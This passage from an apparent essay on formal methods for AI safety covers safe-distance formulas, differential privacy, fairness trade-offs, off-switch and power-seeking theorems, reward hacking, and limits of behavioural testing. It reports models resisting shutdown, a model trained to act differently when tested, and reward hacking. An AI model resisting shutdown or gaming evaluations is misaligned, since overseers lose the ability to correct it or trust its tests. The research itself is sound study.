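The chance of unforeseen cases ranges from almost none to certainty, depending on the system. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart grants that people could make a rule for every case if the world had a finite number of features and they knew all the combinations. A chess program works in such a world and a lift comes close, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations itself, so designers should assume that these will occur.

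The conclusion needs rewording even if all the premises are true. If a concept leaves a new case undecided, a definition that decides it can't be wrong about that case by the concept's own standard. Hart offers a better account. People who ban vehicles to keep a park peaceful haven't decided how much peace they would give up for children with electric toy cars. Their aim becomes definite only when they face the question. Fixing a definition settles such questions "in advance, but also in the dark", and some of the answers will differ from what people would decide after seeing the case.

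How often this happens depends on the concept. Hart observes that a general rule against killing works well because few other facts change people's view of a killing, and exceptions such as self-defence are few and fairly easy to describe. "Reasonable care" depends more on circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening at a junction is usually a trivial burden, but not for a driver taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. The argument therefore rules out a complete and permanently faithful definition of harm, but it is much weaker against a narrow ban on something that is almost always bad.

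### Replies and their costs

Using a stricter condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary can reduce the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one such condition, that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. A park that prohibits vehicles could similarly ban everything with wheels, which would keep out prams and wheelchairs but still admit a hovercraft. The claim that a condition is sufficient for safety itself relies on the open-ended concept of safety, so nobody can prove it for cases that nobody has imagined.

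Designers can also restrict the domain. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full set of rules for specified scenarios and a smaller core set for all other situations, with monitors that check whether the car has left the specified scenarios. This approach depends on the monitors detecting unfamiliar situations, and it provides the fewest guarantees in the situations that designers understand least.

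A system could instead satisfy several specifications at once, each with a different reading of the disputed word. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for using computers to explore alternative definitions of vague legal and ethical terms, though the paper doesn't claim to eliminate open texture. AI systems could also search for cases where two specifications give different results, so that people can decide these cases early. But each added specification forbids more actions, and definitions of "vehicle" written before anyone had thought of delivery drones might all leave them out.

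The remaining option is to use a trained neural network or a panel of people as the predicate. A verifier might prove that the system never takes an action that a certain network labels harmful. But the theorem doesn't establish that the labels are right, so it still relies on an undefined judgement. The network's answer to every input is also fixed once training ends, so the network has the same problem as a written definition and is harder to inspect.

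A panel can decide whether a vague concept applies once a real case arises. A proof written beforehand can't include that decision, but it can establish that the agent never takes certain kinds of action without the panel's approval. Waiting for approval will slow the agent down, and its safety will depend on the panel's judgement and on whether the approval requirement covers enough kinds of action.

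Legal systems already delegate judgement in this way. Hart notes that a legislature may require a "safe system" of work and leave an agency to specify what that means in each industry. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies his theory to AI alignment and emphasises precedents, which are past decisions that guide later disputes about the same rule. AI developers have far fewer precedents to draw on. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) reports that guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios. Each new precedent would change the specification, so somebody would have to check whether the old proof still applied.

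Formal methods can check parts of a judgement without defining the disputed concept. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), software could verify that a legal argument addresses all the required factors in the correct order and links them by valid steps. These checks would not establish that the argument gives each factor the right weight.

### Traffic rules and safe distances

Traffic law is a good test of these ideas because it regulates things that cars can measure but uses phrases such as "safe distance". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues wrote traffic rules abstractly in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), then gave each phrase a concrete meaning with the help of a proof assistant. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalised German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). Temporal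 logic adds symbols for phrases such as "at every later moment" and "at some earlier moment". They explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence.

One German rule lets a car in the right-hand lane pass congested traffic on its left if it drives only slightly faster. Maierhofer and colleagues drew on court decisions and legal advice, but they still had to choose numbers. They set "slightly faster" at less than 20 kilometres per hour faster, and defined congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane moving at 10 kilometres per hour or less. Of the more than 2,500 recorded vehicles they tested, 63 per cent kept the formal safe distance and only about 37 per cent obeyed every rule evaluated. The formulas don't show whether most drivers break the law or the formal rules are stricter than the law as courts apply it.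 The most recent work on such rules is *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for specifying road safety rules and checking compliance.

The best-known definition of a safe distance comes from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

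d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's longest response time.
- a is its greatest possible acceleration during that time.
- b is the rate at which it will then brake, at least.
- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, if it accelerates as hard as it can. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model's safety for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

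The theorem does not set the values of its parameters. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) takes b to be the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and "comfortable" is vague. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, ρ is 1 second, a is 2 metres per second squared and B is 8. The safe distance is then about 103 metres if b is 4 and about 60 metres if b is 6. Unforeseen events are a separate problem, because a front car that hits a fallen bridge will stop faster than any value of B based on brakes allows.

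### Privacy and fairness

Privacy is at least as open-ended as safe driving, yet a formal definition of one part of it has won wide acceptance. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the idea now known as differential privacy in 2006. A program M that uses randomness satisfies the definition with parameter ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of outputs,

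P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

One person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1.

A survey about an embarrassing habit can meet this definition by having respondents flip coins. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the habit says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers can still estimate how common the habit is, but no single answer proves whether the person who gave it has the habit.

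Earlier privacy methods removed names or blurred details, and attackers defeated them by combining the published data with other sources. The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever an attacker knows, and no later processing of the output can weaken it. If a person's data goes into two releases, the sum of the two ε values bounds the total privacy loss.

The definition leaves out much of what people mean by privacy. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then charges a known smoker more. The study hasn't violated his differential privacy, because it would almost certainly have reached the same finding without his data. People agreed on the definition but not on the value of ε. For the redistricting data from the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau used a slightly relaxed version of the definition with a total ε of 19.61, which corresponds to a worst-case factor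 of more than 300 million.

Statistical measures of fairness can give different results for the same program. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. COMPAS's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

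Both could be right. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, q the share of high-risk labels that turn out correct, and c the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels high-risk is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × c

Suppose that in each of two groups, 75 per cent of the people a program labels high-risk reoffend, and the program labels 60 per cent of reoffenders high-risk. If half of the first group reoffend, the program wrongly labels 20 per cent of that group's non-reoffenders high-risk. If a fifth of the second group reoffend, it wrongly labels 5 per cent of that group's non-reoffenders. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no program that labels both some reoffenders and some non-reoffenders high-risk can make all three percentages equal across the groups. Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula that relates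 these percentages, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a similar result.

Every term in the formula is exact, so neither vagueness nor open texture causes the conflict. People want several things from a fair procedure, and they disagree about which to give up. *Metis AI* (2026) cites the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 called such concepts "essentially contested".

Differential privacy succeeded because it replaced a broad concept with a claim about the output probabilities of a program. Because that claim is mathematical, "any two databases" and "any set of outputs" cover every case, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The question of how much privacy is enough became a choice of one number, which people can dispute without rejecting the definition. The safe-distance formula also turns a vague phrase into numbers, but its guarantee depends on brakes,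 roads and other drivers, which may behave unexpectedly. Fairness definitions can be as exact as differential privacy, but none captures a core demand that most people would put ahead of the others.

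## Theorems about idealised agents

Researchers have fully proved theorems that mention goals and values, which seem much harder to define exactly than privacy. These theorems concern idealised agents, which are defined mathematically rather than produced by training. If an agent is defined as maximising the average value of U, its goal is already known from the definition.

### The off-switch game

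In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that has value U to the person. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, and the human knows which. Let q be the probability that she makes the wrong choice.

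| Robot's choice | If worth +10 | If worth −8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability q | 10(1 − q) | −8q | 5 − 9q |

Deferring to a reliable human is best because she blocks the action exactly when it is harmful. If she errs with probability q, the robot's expected payoff is 5 − 9q from deferring and 1 from acting without permission, so it does better by acting without permission when q exceeds 4/9.

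The general theorem assumes that the robot maximises the human's expected utility and that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring to her is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

A robot that is certain of U has no such reason to defer. If it is sure that the action is worth 10 and the human errs once in 100 times, deferring yields 9.9 and acting yields 10, so it bypasses her, even if its certainty is mistaken. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. Deferring isn't always desirable either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

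Later work changes the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), the robot may know things that the human doesn't, and it sometimes avoids shutdown even if she is perfectly rational. For example, she might block a good action because she hasn't seen the evidence for it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

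### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions and fixed probabilities for the state that follows each action. A reward function gives each state a number, a policy chooses an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can shut down permanently or keep running and settle in state A or state B. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutting down is best in two of them, and continuing to run is best in the other four. If the agent could settle in any of 100 running states, shutting down would be best in 1 out of every 101 assignments.

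The option-keeping theorem generalises this argument:

- **Hypotheses.** The agent follows an optimal policy in a Markov decision process. Actions a and b lead to parts of the environment that it can't reach in any other way. Everything it could do after b has a counterpart after a, if we swap the labels of some pairs of states.
- **Conclusion.** Take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. At least as many of these make only a optimal, out of the two actions, as make only b optimal.

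A related result is that agents that maximise long-run average reward tend not to end up staying forever in any one particular state. Shutdown is usually modelled as a state in which the agent stays forever.

The theorem counts reward functions without estimating how likely developers are to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

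Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that such results depend heavily on how the modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in the earlier example, a Dreamland state gets the highest reward in 10 of the 12 assignments, so most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. A sensible agent would probably regard all ten states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict whether it will avoid shutdown.

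### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

Developers can rarely write down a reward function that captures everything they want, so they train a system on a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving the proxy score could make the true score worse. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

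J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy score can't lower the true one.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

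Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act randomly. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, has an average score of ½ under both functions. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is nearly universal:

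- **Hypotheses.** The environment is a Markov decision process. The set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with slightly different probabilities. Neither reward function scores all the policies in the set equally.
- **Conclusion.** If the two functions are unhackable on this set, they rank all its policies in the same order.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If a policy can change slightly in any direction, some change will raise one such sum and lower the other unless both increase in the same direction. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid this problem, because that set also contains an open set, within which policies can still change slightly in any direction.

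If the set of policies is finite and their visit counts do not all lie on one line, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition on visit counts as a small correction, and it proves a similar result about world models. On large sets of policies, an imperfect model will almost unavoidably rank some policy above a better one, and restricting the set to a finite one does not guarantee that this can be avoided. This is a further difficulty for safety guarantees that rely on a world model.

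A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues suggest that their definition may be too strict, since it treats a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score as a problem even if training would never find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true score than some base policy, such as typical human driving. Under a definition of this kind, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the reward functions its method produces are not hackable.

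### Theorems about corrigible agents

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about why such agents are hard to design. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the assumptions of one of them: the agent's preferences are transitive and meet other fairly standard conditions, it plans by predicting its own later choices, and it has no preference about tampering with the shutdown button apart from the consequences. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. An agent with the opposite preference will try to press the button itself.

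The theorem doesn't cover agents with no preference either way, which suggests building such agents. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and the agents learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such agents give up a lot of performance. An agent that could collect many more coins by prolonging its run would still choose a short run half the time.

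Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, writes obedience into the objective. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

α₁ × deference + α₂ × keeping the off switch working + α₃ × truthfulness + α₄ × avoiding irreversible effects + α₅ × success at the task

The deference term is +1 if the agent waits for human approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough that success at the task can't outweigh the safety terms. For example, if waiting adds 100 points, acting alone subtracts 100, and everything else can change the total by at most 150, the agent always waits.

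This agent would defer even to a human who errs 60 per cent of the time, although deferring would then be worth −0.4 in the earlier example. The theorem therefore holds without assuming that the human is competent, but it doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible but harmful, or beneficial but not corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, he also assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.

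Another of his theorems covers many rounds and allows for errors in learning the five terms. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. Its assumptions are more restrictive than they look. Let γ be the weight of the next round's reward relative to this round's. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to be greater than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

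where B is the largest possible value of the task. One margin is at most α₄, and the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ almost ignores the future. The bound also multiplies the learning error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. For ten rounds, that is a factor of more than 400 million. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about an assistant that works on long tasks.

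*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a theorem about an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If the AI became able to escape from a weak inner sandbox, it would press its own off switch before it could escape from a stronger outer one. Developers would therefore never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The theorem assumes that capabilities don't jump suddenly, that developers don't carry on after a shutdown, and that the AI correctly pursues the intended goal.

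### The bridging premise

That last assumption is explicit in the sketch, but applying any of these theorems to a trained network requires a similar one. The theorems have the form "for every agent x, if A(x), then C(x)", where A lists the assumptions and C is the conclusion. To conclude C(N) about a network N, somebody has to establish A(N), that N is an agent of the assumed kind. This bridging premise is a claim about a trained system, and a proof about all agents that satisfy A doesn't establish it.

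A developer can use the off-switch theorem to show that the refund agent will accept being stopped only if she can show that its network assigns something like probabilities to what the shop might want, chooses the option with the highest expected value to the shop, and treats a stop command as evidence about that value. Good performance in training may not show this, because a network that had only learned to ask before large payments might do equally well.

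The premise has to specify which reward function the network maximises, and in which situations. Maximising *some* reward function is not enough, because every policy does that. If all states have the same reward, every policy is optimal.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In a footnote to a revised version of their paper, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they write that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and that this assumption is only sometimes roughly true. They also accept that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption and covers any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. This premise is weaker, but someone still has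 to show that a real training process satisfies it.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to include training in the theorem. They assumed, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. In a new situation with many alternatives to shutdown, most of these functions favour staying on. Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in unfamiliar cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. The conclusion about trained agents depends on a doubtful assumption about what training produces.

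The evidence about real systems doesn't clearly fit any idealised agent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real agents usually treat their goal as settled, which would remove the robot's reason to defer in the off-switch game. It also mentions a rival view that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. According to Thorstad, researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. A theorem about an agent with a fixed goal wouldn't predict such sensitivity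 to wording, unless the instructions are part of the goal.

Defenders of these theorems value them mainly as a way to find flaws in a design before anyone builds it. Thornley presents his as a guide to the search for solutions, and they led to the work on agents with no preference about how long a run lasts. Skalse and colleagues conclude from theirs that developers should use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then test the policy before deployment. Critics such as Thorstad answer that little follows from the theorems about systems found by training until someone defends the extra assumptions needed to apply them. Turner himself now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment.

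Both views can be right because the theorems have two uses. If a developer plans to build an agent that maximises a fixed reward and to switch it off if it misbehaves, her plan already includes the bridging premise, and the theorems show that the two parts of the plan conflict. Someone who uses the theorems to predict what a trained network will do needs evidence that the network has goals of the assumed kind.

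## Claims about the goals and intentions of a trained system

To apply the off-switch theorem to the refund agent, the shop has to establish that the network chooses whatever it expects to be best for the shop. That is a claim about the network's goal, and nobody can look for evidence of it before deciding what it means for a network to have a goal G. Researchers have proposed three kinds of definition:

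- *As-if.* The network has goal G if it behaves as if it were maximising G. The evidence is a record of its behaviour.
- *Causal.* The network has goal G if it would behave differently when its actions affected G differently. The evidence comes from experiments that change the consequences of its actions.
- *Internal.* The network has goal G if some structure inside it represents G and drives its choices. The evidence comes from its weights and its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce as it runs.

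### Behaving as if it had a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure of how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random.

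In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Because real mice make mistakes, the method considers every possible success rate, takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, and keeps whichever prediction fits the mouse best. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is "towards the cheese with probability 0.8". The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is

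0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Anyone can calculate goal-directedness in a small environment with a known policy, so a claim such as "this policy scores at least 0.5 for U" can be a theorem.

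A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because U predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for any system that does worse than chance.

A system can also achieve a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. An earlier as-if definition could count it as an agent, because the rock is perfect for reducing the flow of water and the definition depends only on what a system actually does.

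### Changing behaviour when the consequences change

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock in a pipe, for example, isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

A mouse on ice heads left or right to find cheese, but slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of getting it. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that has time to learn this will head left. It will also head left if they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side.

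Such experiments can also distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, a mouse that cared only about cheese would stop adjusting to the ice.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on these experiments correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which goals they serve. But the proof assumes that every agent maximises its expected utility whatever the experimenters change, and whether a trained network does this is much of what a developer would want to find out.

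Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Oddly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent by itself either, because it usually stops changing when training ends, although the policy together with its training process is. Language models are less clear-cut, since they can respond to new information in a prompt without any change to their weights.

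### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a similar way. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

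More formally, let π be the agent's policy and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intended Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended each outcome.)

This definition uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which are hard to find in a real AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. Under it, an agent intends Y if it changes its policy once Y is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximises expected utility under every possible change to its environment and switches policy only for a strictly higher utility.

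In very small games, a program can settle claims about intention by checking every case. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) does this for a game in which an army defends or retreats while an enemy watches. The army is usually strong but sometimes weak. A weak army would rather retreat, but it defends to look strong. It would retreat if the enemy were certain not to attack, so it defends with the intention of preventing an attack.

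The intentions of trained systems are harder to judge. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level. One trained agent kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed its route to get the coin, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

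A test of GPT-4 was more ambiguous. When a user asked it to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, it did so. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence did more than guarantee that he knew how to make C-4, because it also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject until then, or it may have recognised it already and the name led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

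The shop would run into the same difficulty. Suppose its agent keeps asking customers for a second photo of their receipt. The shop could tell the agent that the warehouse has already confirmed the purchase. If it then stops asking, it was probably checking claims. If it stops only when told that the customer will give up anyway, it may have been trying to make customers give up. But that message might also make a language model more sympathetic, and it would then stop for a different reason.

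### One behaviour, opposite goals

Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't determine its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains a policy π using a reward function R, which describes the system's goal, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The paper is about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

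Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p is a perfect maximiser, −p is a perfect minimiser. A system that always does what is best for R behaves exactly like one that always does what is worst for −R. If the refund agent pays every customer what she is owed, it may want to pay customers and always choose the best action for that goal, or it may want to cheat them and always choose the worst action for that goal. A third explanation is a planner that produces π regardless of its reward function, in which case the agent could have any goal.

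Maximising R and minimising −R are the same thing only as long as the system stays the same. If somebody improves its planning, an agent that wants to pay customers will get even better at paying them, while an agent that wants to cheat them but currently fails will start to succeed.

The difference also matters for a machine built to learn what a person wants and then help her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with her behaviour gives that policy a loss, relative to the best policy, of at least half the largest possible loss.

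Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Changing p and R into −p and −R takes only two minus signs, so both explanations are about equally simple.

A preference for simplicity may even favour useless explanations. A program that produces p and R needs only a short addition to produce π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π. An explanation whose planner ignores the reward function is about as simple as π. A realistic account of a person also has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how bad they were, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because for any explanation, someone could design a language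 that expresses it in a single character.

Extra assumptions can exclude the unwanted explanations. For example, assuming that a system usually prefers better options to worse ones rules out the agent that wants to cheat customers and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as rational and can't be inferred from observation alone. The theorems about agents and intention also need a normative assumption, that the system maximises its utility. A developer who assumes that a network wants whatever its training rewarded can be wrong. In CoinRun, training rewarded getting the coin, but one agent learned to run to the end of the level.

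### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Bellot and colleagues ask how well observers could predict an AI system if they knew its goal and knew that it pursued that goal rationally. The system has an internal causal model of the world and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observers have watched the system. The observers see the decisions and their results, but not the model.

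In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for five equally common types of patient. Two types have healthy blood pressure, and A cures one of them while B cures both. Each treatment cures one of the other three types. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

Nobody has seen how the last three types respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy. According to the AI's model, each treatment might cure none of them or all of them:

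| | Cured before | Fewest the AI might expect with the second drug | Most the AI might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Treatment B | 3 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 5 in 5 |

B's expected advantage could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Observers can't rule out either treatment, although B was clearly better before.

Bellot and colleagues prove a formula for such ranges that determines exactly when observers can rule out a decision. Observers can rule out decisions more often if the new conditions were already common. If nine in ten patients had had healthy blood pressure from the start, the AI's expectation for each treatment could vary by only 0.1. Observing the system in several environments also helps. But if the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows how, observers can't rule out anything.

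The ranges widen if the goal is uncertain. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, under which at least 90 per cent of healthy patients count as healthy. B's advantage could then be anything from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observers know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to health, they can infer nothing about its choice from its past behaviour.

These limits apply to every method that relies only on behaviour, so better statistics won't remove them. To prove that the refund agent will behave well in a new market, the shop would need evidence from similar conditions or further assumptions about the agent's model of the world.

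### Systems that behave differently when tested

An AI system might also recognise when people are testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for systems that follow different norms but produce the same results under evaluation. His theorem is as follows:

- **Hypotheses.** The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions. The possible systems include some whose behaviour can depend on signs that they are being tested. Two of the possible systems behave identically in all the interactions the evaluator sees, and differently in others.
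- **Conclusion.** No test based on those interactions can determine which of the two systems the evaluator has.

The assumption about the two systems is almost the same as the conclusion. The proof doesn't depend on a system being able to recognise tests, because any finite test leaves some interactions out. That ability matters in practice because it lets a system treat a test differently from an otherwise similar request by a real user.

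To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when a prompt made it obvious that it was being evaluated and to behave differently when the prompt only implied this. Because he trained the model to do this, it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces such systems. Tests can still find violations and measure how well a system complies under the tested conditions, so he doesn't conclude that testing is useless.

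He also bounds how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the information, in nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), that the system's input gives it about which of the two it is in. If tests and real use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). For example, if the system's only clue is right 55 per cent of the time, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Developers can therefore learn more from tests that are hard to recognise. But a bound of 10 points is far too loose to be reassuring about a disastrous action, and fake customers may be easy to tell from real ones.

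### Looking inside the network

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate what it would do on any input, including inputs no evaluator has tried. Pérez-Acle says that for a gatekeeper who can read a program's code, the remaining obstacle is computational, not informational. The same is true here, because there are too many inputs to try them all. Having the weights doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who already assume complete knowledge of behaviour.

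The weights also contain information about how the network reaches its choices, and an internal definition of a goal could use it. Researchers often train a probe, a simple function h that takes a network's activations and returns a label. One could then say that a network has goal G on a set of inputs X if, for every x in X:

1. h returns G.
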